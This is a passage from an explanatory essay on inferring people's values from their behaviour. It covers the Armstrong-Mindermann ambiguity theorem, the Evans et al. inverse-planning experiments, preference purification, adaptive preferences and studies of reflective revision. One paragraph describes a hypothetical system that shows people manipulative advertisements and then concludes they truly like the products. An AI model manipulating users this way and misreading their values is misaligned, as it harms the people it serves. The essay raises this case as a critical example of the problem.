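| Rational, with reward R | 1 | −1 | Takes the highest score | Water |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 1 | Takes the lowest score | Bleach |
| Fixed habit, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Takes water whatever the scores | Nothing makes a difference |

Under the anti-rational explanation, Fred wants bleach and always picks the wrong glass. This is absurd, but none of his choices can refute it, because reversing both his goals and his way of choosing yields the same predictions as the rational explanation in every situation. His choices cannot refute the habit explanation either, because its planner contains the policy and does not use the reward.

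The general proof uses that last planner. For any policy, there is a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward function. Fred's behaviour determines only the result of combining p with R, so it is compatible with a reward of zero, a love of water, or a passion for collecting stamps.

This ambiguity differs from two others known in inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that doubling every score leaves the same options best, which is harmless. The second is that a single environment may reveal too little about a rational agent's goals, which an observer can fix by watching the agent in other environments. When the agent's rationality is also unknown, the ambiguity is not harmless, and watching the agent in more environments does not remove it.

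The ambiguity can lead anyone trying to help to choose badly. Regret is the gap between the best attainable score and the score obtained. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever a helper does, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. In Fred's case, handing him water gives a regret of 0 if he is rational and 2 if he is anti-rational. Handing him bleach gives a regret of 2 if he is rational and 0 if he is anti-rational. A helper that refused to assume anything could do no better than toss a coin, with an expected regret of 1 on either explanation.

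### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Scientists choose among the countless curves that pass through any set of data points by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the same preference for simplicity does not justify dismissing the anti-rational Fred. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. It is written K below, which is different from the K used for Fred's beliefs.

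Their argument compares every explanation with the policy it has to reproduce. Anyone who has p and R can compute the policy by applying one to the other, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

The degenerate explanations, which carry no information about what the person wants, can be written down using little more than the policy. The habit explanation is the policy plus the instruction "ignore the reward". The perfectly rational explanation gives a score of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then adds the instruction "take the highest score". Two minus signs turn this into the anti-rational version. All three are therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest possible explanation.

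That recipe for a rational person also shows the problem with explaining everything Fred does as rational. It gives a score of 1 to drinking from the unlabelled glass of bleach, so his mistake counts as exactly what he wanted.

A sensible explanation of Fred's behaviour, one that most people would accept, has to record where he errs and by how much. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods. The explanation would have to give the strength of this effect for Fred and account for why it is greater with chocolate than with wine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing Fred's policy takes a million bits, a degenerate explanation takes 100 more, and the sensible explanation takes 10,000 more. A simplicity prior weights each explanation by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The degenerate explanation then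 starts with 2^9,900 times the weight of the sensible one, and no observation will change this ratio, because both predict the same behaviour.

The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is an unproven conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that the line between error and value depends on who draws it. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed over which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. If a simple rule could derive the right line from behaviour, someone should have found it by now.

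A fair objection to this half of the argument is that goals help to compress behaviour. If Fred wants coffee, an observer can predict his route through a strange town without a list of every turn, so the shortest program for his policy may well contain something like his goals. But this would only make the sensible explanation about as simple as the degenerate ones, not simpler. The reversed version would always be about as simple too, because it adds only two minus signs.

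Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. In some programming languages the sensible explanation can be written as a single character, but choosing such a language requires already knowing which explanation is sensible. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard cases, but it would still allow an explanation in which Fred acts from habit in half of all situations and perfectly rationally in the rest.

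### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People nevertheless routinely judge what others want and when they are mistaken. They agree, for example, that Fred doesn't want bleach. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

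Economists who rely on revealed preferences assume that people choose rationally. This often works well enough, but someone who misses a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to miss it. A looser assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make mistakes at random. This allows for occasional slips but has trouble with a smoker who lapses every day, because the lapses look like strong evidence of a preference for smoking. Another approach treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a limited brain in the environment where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this makes human goals roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

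The assumptions could also come from the person, which is appealing because the extrapolation is meant to be theirs. An extrapolator might assume, for example, that Fred can be mistaken in anything he does but not in what he says about how he wants his life to go. But people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and people miss some of their own biases. An extrapolator that interviewed Fred on another day might get a different account of what counts as a mistake.

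Armstrong later proposed starting from much smaller pieces, called *partial preferences*. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes these as simple comparisons in which A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The extrapolator sorts them into levels, since some preferences are about other preferences, and combines them from the top level down into a utility function over whole histories of the world. The plan assumes that a comparison someone makes in their own head is evidence of their values, and that higher levels should govern lower ones. Fred's view that hatred is no reason to kill would therefore outrank his wish to kill Steve. A person who thought their principles were mostly pretence might want the lower levels to govern instead.

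An extrapolator could also learn the assumptions from the judgments many people make about one another, but it would then be using data about people other than Fred.

These assumptions matter even more when the system inferring a person's values also influences that person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they really like them. The purchases are equally consistent with people rationally pursuing a new want and with people whose wants never changed but whose choices were taken over by the advertisements. A system that already had the right reward function could tell these cases apart, because manipulated people do badly by that standard, but it couldn't infer the reward function from the purchases.

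### Inferring preferences together with mistakes

Evans and colleagues show how much an extrapolator can infer once it has some normative assumptions. Their model allows for two kinds of error, false beliefs and *time-inconsistency*, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them. They represent time-inconsistency by hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the agent takes $100 now. A month ahead, $100 on day 30 counts as about $3.23 and $110 on day 31 as about $3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110, but when day 30 comes it takes the $100.

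Agents of this kind differ in how well they know themselves. On a small street map, a *naive* agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, expecting to keep to its plan, but comes close to a donut store on the way and goes in. A *sophisticated* agent with similar tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the cafe.

The model works backwards from such walks. It considers many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, degree of discounting and amount of random noise, and computes how probable each one is given the observed actions:

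P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent).

In the model, an agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility). If α is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it comes closer to always taking the best option. From the walk that ends at the donut store, the model infers that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, it must value the cafe more than the donuts, because it set out for the cafe, but only a little more, because it stopped at the donut store. The longer route is also ambiguous. If a noodle shop along it has closed, the agent may have been avoiding donuts, or it may have wanted noodles without knowing about the closure.

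The model can infer that an agent prefers the option it chooses less often. Over three walks, an agent ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, and the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that did not allow for time-inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues then showed people the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people were told that the agent knew the area and saw two earlier walks that suggested it liked the cafe. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3, and rated giving in to temptation highest for the direct route and avoiding temptation highest for the longer one. In the second experiment, 31 people explained the direct route and 40 the longer one in their own words, without seeing the earlier walks or being told that the agent knew the area. They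 mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs. In the third, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the cafe, compared with 59 per cent for the model.

The first two results are better evidence than the third. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points around the 54 per cent, so an even split remains possible. If each person gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual 95 per cent margin would be about 14 points. The experiments compare the model with human judges, not with anybody's real preferences. They suggest that the model shares some of people's normative assumptions, but agreement can't show that those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for further work.

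The model assumes that α can't be negative, which rules out an agent that longs for bleach and always avoids it. If α could be negative, reversing its sign and the sign of every utility would leave the probability of each action unchanged, so the anti-rational explanation would fit the behaviour equally well. The model also treats the undiscounted utilities as the agent's preferences and the discounting as a bias. Someone who thinks a person can reasonably care more about the near future would count some of the discounting as part of the agent's values, and might then conclude that the agent prefers donuts after all.

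A more recent method, reported in *From Weights to Words* (2026), infers people's preference profiles from their choices and then lets them make structured edits, which further improved accuracy. In head-to-head comparisons, participants preferred the method's profiles and judged its predictions more accurate. Editing lets people supply assumptions that their choices leave out. But an edit is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies, and a profile can correctly predict the smoker's next cigarette whether or not the smoker values smoking.

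### The inner rational agent

The agents on Evans and colleagues' map have definite utilities underneath their errors, but actual people may not. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise this objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* against behavioural welfare economics, which tries to judge what is good for people who choose inconsistently. Economists in this field often treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes, and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach, which they call *preference purification*, implicitly treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside an outer psychological shell.

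A hypothetical cafeteria customer, Fred, takes fruit when the fruit comes first on the counter, and cake when the cake comes first. Thoma (2020) notes that real people do choose differently between contexts even when the change doesn't seem relevant to the choice. A purifier wants to know what Fred would take if he reasoned correctly. But Fred already knows how both foods taste and how they affect his health, and he has made no logical error. Correct reasoning might persuade him that the order of the dishes is irrelevant, but he would still have to choose between fruit and cake. To get an answer, the purifier has to assume that Fred has a settled underlying preference between the two, and that the order of the dishes distorts how he acts on it.

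This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Their theorem allows for Fred to have a true ranking that nobody can infer from his behaviour, whereas here he may not have one at all. The belief-substitution recipe has the same weakness, because it assumes that a definite V remains after the extrapolator corrects K.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, questioned the argument in a reply, distinguishing the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis from the claim that economists have little evidence about them. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues clarified what they meant by behavioural welfare economics and acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach.

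*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by moving from a procedural to a structural notion of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, which suggests a perfect reasoner inside them. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and the paper argues that it can support purification without any inner agent. For instance, Fred might have resolved to eat less sugar and think it silly to let the arrangement of a counter decide his lunch. A preference for fruit fits those attitudes better than a preference for cake, even if no part of him has preferred fruit all along.

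This answers the objection when a person's other attitudes favour one side. But if Fred has made no resolution about sugar and cares equally little about everything else that bears on lunch, a stable preference for cake is as coherent as a stable preference for fruit. An extrapolator should then report spread, or let Fred choose from whatever counter is in front of him. The inner rational agent would be a fiction here, but treating it as one does little harm, since Fred loses nothing he cares about either way. It would matter much more if his choice between two careers, or about whether to have children, depended on which option he considered first.

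### What a brain scan would settle

If the only problem is a lack of evidence about Fred, a complete scan of his brain would be the best evidence available. But as Yudkowsky recognised, the extrapolator would still need a procedure for inferring from the scan what Fred wants. The theorem concerns behaviour, and a scan contains more than behaviour, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a scan could remove the need for normative assumptions.

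Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which looking inside a person's mind does seem to help. A poker player holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Her opponent can beat her only with the two remaining tens, one of the 990 pairs he could hold, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter and seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. The call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

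Her algorithm could show whether she is trying to win or lose. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The algorithm shows her aim only if the label "chance of winning" is correct. If the quantity in the second version is actually her chance of losing, she calls when she expects to win and is after the money. A brain's states have no labels, so the extrapolator has to work out what each one stands for.

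Identifying beliefs in a brain scan is hard, but it looks like ordinary science. If a brain state rises when the player is dealt good cards and falls when she is dealt bad ones, it is plausibly an estimate of her chances. A scan could also count against some of the stranger explanations of Fred's choice between the two glasses. If his brain compares the contents before he moves, he isn't acting from blind habit. If nothing in it ranks bleach at the top and then reverses the ranking, there is little reason to accept the anti-rational explanation. Even this assumes that a value is whatever does the ranking, though few people would dispute that here.

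The assumption is harder to apply when several mechanisms do the ranking. Suppose a scan of the smoker finds a craving that leads to smoking and a separate planning process that favours quitting but is usually overridden. The smoker values smoking if values are whatever controls behaviour, but values quitting if they are whatever the smoker would endorse when asked. If values are whatever brings the most satisfaction, the answer could be either, and someone would have to measure satisfaction to find out. The scan can supply all the facts needed to apply each definition, but it can't determine which definition to use. It may also turn out that no part of the brain corresponds to a value, and that "what the smoker wants" is a summary that observers compute from many parts. Observers would then have to choose how to summarise them.

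Fred's plan to kill Steve has the same structure. Yudkowsky sides with Fred's moral belief against his hatred because Fred himself does. A neuroscientist who had the same scan but no rule for siding with the motive Fred endorses would find that the belief and the hatred are both real mechanisms in Fred, and could correctly predict the murder.

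## How extrapolated preferences come apart from stated ones

Even if an extrapolator has a good model of a person and a defensible way of telling their values from their errors, what the person says they want can differ from what their extrapolated self wants. There are at least five reasons for this. The person may have a false belief, may not have finished thinking, may disown the desire they stated, may have formed it when they had few options, or may never have considered the question. The extrapolator can be much more confident in some of these cases than in others.

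### False beliefs about means

The extrapolator has to change only one belief in its model of Fred to work out which box he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. It could be wrong about where the diamond is or about whether Fred wants it. If it is 95 per cent sure that the diamond is in box B and, independently, 90 per cent sure that Fred wants the diamond, it can be about 86 per cent sure (0.95 × 0.90) that an informed Fred would ask for box B. It can usually check by telling Fred where the diamond is and seeing whether he changes his request.

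The extrapolator needs to know why the person wants the thing they ask for. A friend who asks for orange juice because they are thirsty would accept lemonade if they learned there was no juice. A friend who needs the juice for a cake would not, although both made the same request.

### Reasoning not carried through

The person with the elaborate plan for reaching a banana has no false beliefs but would find a simpler plan by thinking for longer. An extrapolator can predict this with some confidence because the simpler plan gets the same banana with less work, which the person would see at once. It should be less confident when further thought would change the person's goals. For example, whether someone gives up revenge on the Capulets may depend on which arguments they hear, and perhaps on the order they hear them in.

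A person's own statements sometimes show that their reasoning is unfinished. If someone endorses a rule and then makes choices that break it, either the rule or the choices have to change, and the extrapolator has to predict which. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on what people do when they face such a conflict.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first decided which rules they would allow to make choices for them. The list included six standard axioms of decision theory and six deliberately unappealing opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". They accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent of the time. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many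 of which had led people to break the axioms in earlier research. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule and their choices on one screen, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Real money depended on their answers at every stage.

For example, suppose a black lottery offers a 20 per cent chance of $10, a grey one offers a 40 per cent chance of $6, and a white one offers a 20 per cent chance of $7. Someone might pick black from all three, but pick grey when white is removed. White is plainly worse than black, so removing it should make no difference.

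Accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. People broke axioms they had accepted 30 per cent of the time and axioms they had not accepted 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that people resolved in each way. Some rows don't add up to 100 because people also made other changes, some of which left the conflict in place.

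| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
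| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one should not change your choice | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Replacing a part that two lotteries share should not change your choice | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| All six | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |

When people resolved a conflict by changing only the rule or only the choice, they kept the rule nearly four times out of five. This gives an extrapolator some reason to expect a person to keep their principles and revise the particular choices that conflict with them. But in more than a third of conflicts, people kept both. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to a rule, they left 33 per cent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 per cent of their last, which suggests that many were tired, not necessarily content with the contradiction.

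A shorter online experiment with 500 people gives less support to principles. It tested only independence, the axiom about mixing in a third lottery, and its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed them to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of cases, and they did the same just as often for its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave these participants a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. People who scored above average changed their choices in 27 per cent and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent. This compares different people, so it doesn't show what anyone would do after thinking better, but it gives no support to the assumption that they would side with the axiom.

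In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data so that people with many conflicts would not dominate the result. They tested whether people were more willing to bring their choices into line with each axiom than with its opposite, and found a clear difference only for the first two axioms in the table. The lack of a clear difference for the third means little, because very few people had accepted its opposite, which left almost nothing to compare it with.

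They then repeated the test of the first rule online with 451 Americans. On average, people who had broken the rule brought 21 per cent of their violations into line with it, compared with 7 per cent for its opposite. Calculated the same way, the figures for the original laboratory sample were 71 and 17 per cent. An extrapolator that relied on the laboratory figure would greatly overestimate how often people like the online participants correct their violations.

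When people don't revise, they may have understood the rule and rejected it, or they may not have seen how it applies. An extrapolator has to know which, because more thought could remove a misunderstanding but would not change a considered rejection. Bayle and colleagues point out that three of the four rules without a clear effect involve mixtures of lotteries, which are harder to follow. They also cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept violating independence after reading arguments for it, which looks more like rejection.

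Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary investments for retirement, without asking them to endorse any rule. They presented mathematically identical choices in different ways. One screen might show a gamble in two stages, and another the same gamble with the probabilities already multiplied together. Of the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, 26 per cent had at first given different answers to those two versions.

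The researchers then showed students pairs of their own answers and let them change one, both or neither. About half the pairs were already consistent, to test whether students would revise their answers just because they were asked. The returning students revised 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9 per cent of the consistent ones. After several rounds over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible, and circular preferences fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

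One kind of inconsistency didn't decline at all. Students chose differently depending on whether the screen also showed what could have happened earlier but didn't. A person may reasonably feel differently about $100,000 a year if they have just missed $150,000, even though in theory this history is irrelevant because it can't affect what they will get. An extrapolator that removed this sensitivity would remove something students kept through every round of reconsideration.

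Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the random variation in students' choices fell by 70 per cent after they revised them, while their average aversion to risk showed no clear change. The estimate of the average is imprecise, and some students may have become more cautious while others became less so. If the estimate is right, reconsideration mostly made these students' answers more consistent with one another, without making the students more cautious or more daring overall.

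The consistent pairs don't rule out the possibility that students who saw two different answers side by side guessed that the researchers wanted them to match. The unappealing rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment are a better check, because people who only wanted to please the researchers would have changed their choices to fit those rules too. Participants did this in 20 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35 per cent.

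Benjamin and colleagues connect their method to Railton's view of a person's good. They assume that reconsidered choices are closer to those a person would make after full deliberation and without error, but acknowledge that partial progress towards ideal conditions may not bring choices any closer. They found no sign that students revised their choices in one direction and then back within a session, but each session lasted at most two hours, and the questions concerned money and odds. In both experiments, people made small corrections by comparing answers they had recently given, so their revisions are poor evidence of what they would want after a year of thinking about whether to have children.

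### Desires a person disowns

Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people, but the real cause is a hatred he disowns. Yudkowsky also describes an earlier version of the case, in which Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously thinks murder is wrong. In that version, Fred's stated preference already matches his volition, so an extrapolator that always treated hidden desires as more genuine than stated ones would get his volition wrong. Always trusting stated preferences would fail in the version where Fred says he wants to protect people. In both versions, the extrapolator has to identify which of his desires Fred endorses.

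In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He was especially interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. He compared an addict who hates his craving and struggles against it with one who is glad to have it. Both take the drug, but only the first acts on a desire he wants to be without. A third addict has no view on which of his desires he should act on.

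Fred is like the first addict, except that he doesn't know what is moving him. The extrapolator can therefore change him in two ways. The first is to show him that his reason for the killing is a rationalization. If he then drops the plan, greater self-knowledge was enough. If he recognizes his hatred and still wants Steve dead, his volition excludes the killing only because the extrapolator also makes him more like the person he wishes to be. This second change is harder to justify to Fred while he is planning the killing, because he may say that he has changed his mind about hatred.

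Yudkowsky suspects that this medium-distance result would seem much closer if people routinely modified their own minds. Fred's horror at his earlier self would then seem as ordinary as his disappointment when he opens an empty box. Distance therefore depends partly on which changes are familiar to the person.

A second-order desire can also be the mistake. Consider a gay man whose upbringing taught him that loving men is shameful, and who wishes he could stop. Like Fred, he has a desire he wants to be rid of, so an extrapolator that always sided with the second-order desire would remove his love. Yudkowsky's description of Fred suggests a way to tell the two cases apart. Fred would still want to be free of hatred after he stopped believing in celestial beings, but the gay man might no longer want to change if he learned that what he had heard about gay people was false, or lived for a year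 among friends who did not share his family's views. The extrapolator can be confident about removing a desire only to the extent that the person would still want to be rid of it after such changes in belief and experience.

### Wants shaped by narrow options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a social theorist, used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people living in lasting poverty may learn to be content with very little, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they are doing.

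In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes meeting women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as bad and to demand better. If someone had asked them beforehand what they wanted, they might not have mentioned clean water.

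Learning a fact may not be enough to explain the difference between what these women said they wanted and what they would want. They might have known that other villages had clean water without seeing it as something for people like them. The extrapolator has to model how they would respond if the option were really open to them, or if they had lived with it for a while. Yudkowsky's conditions don't mention having more options. The closest is knowing more, if that includes knowing what another life would be like.

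Elster suggests that adaptive preferences, which come from adjusting to circumstances, can be recognised because they tend to reverse when the circumstances do, whereas preferences that come from learning tend to last. Someone who prefers the country whenever they live in the country and the city whenever they live in the city has probably learned little about either. An extrapolator could test for this in a model of the person by opening and closing options and checking whether the preference follows them.

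The test doesn't show which preference to trust. Suppose a pianist loses the use of a hand, becomes a teacher, and comes to love teaching more than she ever loved performing. If the extrapolator models her with a healthy hand, she might return to the stage. But her love of teaching may be as well informed as any preference she has had, even though an injury led her to it. The extrapolator also can't look for preferences that circumstances did not shape, because even someone who grew up with every advantage learned to want what was available.

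The extrapolator should therefore be less confident here than when it corrects a belief. It can be fairly sure that a woman who has become used to dirty water would prefer clean water once she had it, because better health would help her get many other things she wants. It can't be nearly as sure that she would leave her village or her marriage. Nussbaum doesn't rely on people's desires alone, and lists capabilities that every person should have, such as bodily health and the freedom to take part in politics. Such a list may be a good guide to policy, but it isn't derived from the woman's own values, so using it to decide what she wants would not be extrapolation.

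### Questions the person has never considered

A person can also have no stated preference on a question. Fred the hunter-gatherer, for example, has none about the code for a benevolent AI. If someone pressed him for an opinion, he would have to make one up, and it would tell the extrapolator very little. To reach a considered answer, he would have to learn the relevant facts and also settle moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask.

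How confidently we can predict a person's answers varies widely, even among questions that are equally new to them. Some questions only require applying values the person already has, as when Fred objects to the paperclip machine. Other questions would require Fred to form new values, and his present mind may not determine how he would form them.

Yudkowsky responds to this uncertainty by treating warnings and recommendations differently. He imagines an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand now. He thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. The same rule makes sense for one person. If an extrapolator thinks that Fred might someday care about a box of old letters he has never read,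 it can advise him not to burn them without advising him to spend the winter studying them. If the prediction is wrong, the letters will have taken up a little space, but he could never undo burning them.

### Wanting something to remain unknown

In the cases so far, giving a person more knowledge has either helped to reveal what they want or done no harm. But it can be self-defeating for an *obscurantist*, someone who wants something to remain unknown, because informing the extrapolated self removes the ignorance the person wanted to keep.

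In the easier version, the person wants only to avoid knowing something themselves. Suppose a woman has an even chance of having inherited the gene for Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, and refuses to take the test. Her informed self already knows the result, so it can no longer avoid finding out. But it can still advise that nobody tell the actual woman.

The advisor must still be careful about when it recommends silence. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and that for her, good news would be worth 10, bad news −30, and not knowing 0. If the advisor tells her only good news and she understands that policy, she will take silence as bad news, so she learns the result either way. The expected value is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, the same as always telling her, while never telling her is worth 0. The advisor should therefore choose a policy for both possible results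 before it looks at the actual one. Being fully informed makes its job harder here, because the best advice must not depend on the actual result.

In the harder version, the person wants nobody to know. For example, someone may feel that the fate of a lost expedition should remain a mystery for ever. If the extrapolated self counts as somebody, the extrapolator violates this wish by telling that self what happened. The extrapolated self might then say that it no longer cares about the mystery, but only because it knows what happened, so its answer may be worthless as a guide to the person's preferences. This resembles Sobel's problem of the first kiss, in which having one experience makes another impossible to judge.

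The extrapolator could leave out what happened to the expedition and correct everything else. It can exclude that topic without first learning the answer. The extrapolated self could also learn how people felt when other mysteries they treasured were solved, and then say whether it still wants this one left alone. This would show whether the wish rests on a mistake, such as overestimating how disappointing answers usually are. Yudkowsky's rule that a volition should take into account only what the person wants it to seems to permit leaving this fact out.

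However, anyone could use the same exception to protect an ordinary mistake. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet who would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled. Fred wants the diamond and will miss out on it because of his ignorance, whereas the person who loves the mystery accepts that they will never find out. An extrapolator could therefore respect a wish for ignorance if the person would stand by it after understanding in general terms what they would lose.

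Some of a person's wants would disappear if they had full information. These wants are counterexamples to any definition of a person's good as what they would want with full information. An extrapolator that only tries to find out what people value can treat such wants separately, if it can recognise them.

### Predicting one's own later preferences

Asking people what they expect to want in the future would spare an extrapolator much of this work only if people can foresee how they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, asking some how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds,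 since both concerned the same decade of life.

In one study, 2,717 people rated how important ten values, such as security and success, were to them now and had been ten years earlier or would be ten years later. In another, 7,130 people said whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby had been the same ten years earlier or would be the same ten years later. In both studies, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported over the past one. The gap was smaller among older participants, but those over 50 still showed it.

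Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the evidence relies on people's memories of who they used to be. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions could be accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out by comparing their results with those of 3,808 other adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The similarity between two sets of answers, where higher values mean less change, was 0.52 for the people who took the test twice, 0.51 for current and remembered personality, and 0.65 for current and predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember past change fairly accurately but underestimate future change. However, the comparison used different people and different tests, and it covered personality, not values. For preferences, the researchers relied on the argument that people are unlikely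 to misremember who their best friend was.

Comparing amounts of change also raises a statistical problem. Suppose someone's interest in religion is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over the next decade. Their best single prediction is no change, even though they are certain to change by one point. Across many such people, the average predicted amount of change is zero and the average actual amount is one, even though nobody has made a mistake. Their future preferences have spread, in the earlier sense, which a single prediction can't express. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking in what way. Here too, people predicted less change than older people reported.

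Later studies followed the same people over time. *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) compared how satisfied 2,390 American adults expected to be with their lives in ten years with how satisfied they reported being nine years later. On a scale from 0 to 10, their satisfaction moved up or down by an average of 0.97 points, compared with the 0.82 they had predicted, which fits the illusion. But only 36 per cent expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent expected too much. Adults in their thirties to fifties tended to expect too much improvement, and those in their seventies too much decline. However, life satisfaction is not a value or a preference, since a person can become much less satisfied without changing what they want.

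*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) included values. On average, people underestimated how much they would change and, later, how much they had changed. This supports Quoidbach and colleagues' claim that people underestimate future change, but suggests that memory is less reliable than they had thought. People particularly overlooked changes for the worse, so they expected to improve more than they did.

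These errors make people's predictions less useful as forecasts. But someone who expects to become more patient and generous has still told the extrapolator something about who they wish they were, even if they don't change that way.

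## Whether reflection leads one person to one answer

People often misjudge how their preferences will change, but there may also be no single way they would change. The phrase "what Fred would want if he knew more and thought longer" implies that there is exactly one answer. If two equally careful extrapolations of Fred produced different wants, the extrapolator would have to choose between them, combine them, or admit that Fred's volition is unsettled.

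The results could differ for at least three reasons. Fred might reach different values depending on the order in which he meets facts, arguments and experiences (*path dependence*). He might also reach different values depending on whether the extrapolator starts with him at twenty or at sixty. And different procedures for improving his thinking might give different answers, even with the same starting point and the same arguments.

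Reflection might also never finish. A person is in *reflective equilibrium* when they have adjusted their judgements and principles until the two fit together. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, an online comment from 2013, notes that philosophers usually mean a temporary state that a new argument can upset, while others mean the final state after someone has considered every argument. Extrapolation seems to need the final state, but nobody has shown that each person has exactly one. A person might reach different final states depending on the order in which they consider the arguments, or might never reach one because they keep changing their position as they revisit old arguments.

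### The order in which arguments arrive

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of paired imaginary cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two other groups. Some pairs concerned the doctrine of double effect, which treats causing a death as a means to an end as worse than causing one as a foreseen side effect. Others concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, or moral luck, as when two people are equally careless but only one causes harm. If careful thought removes the influence of order, it should do so for philosophers judging cases from their own field.

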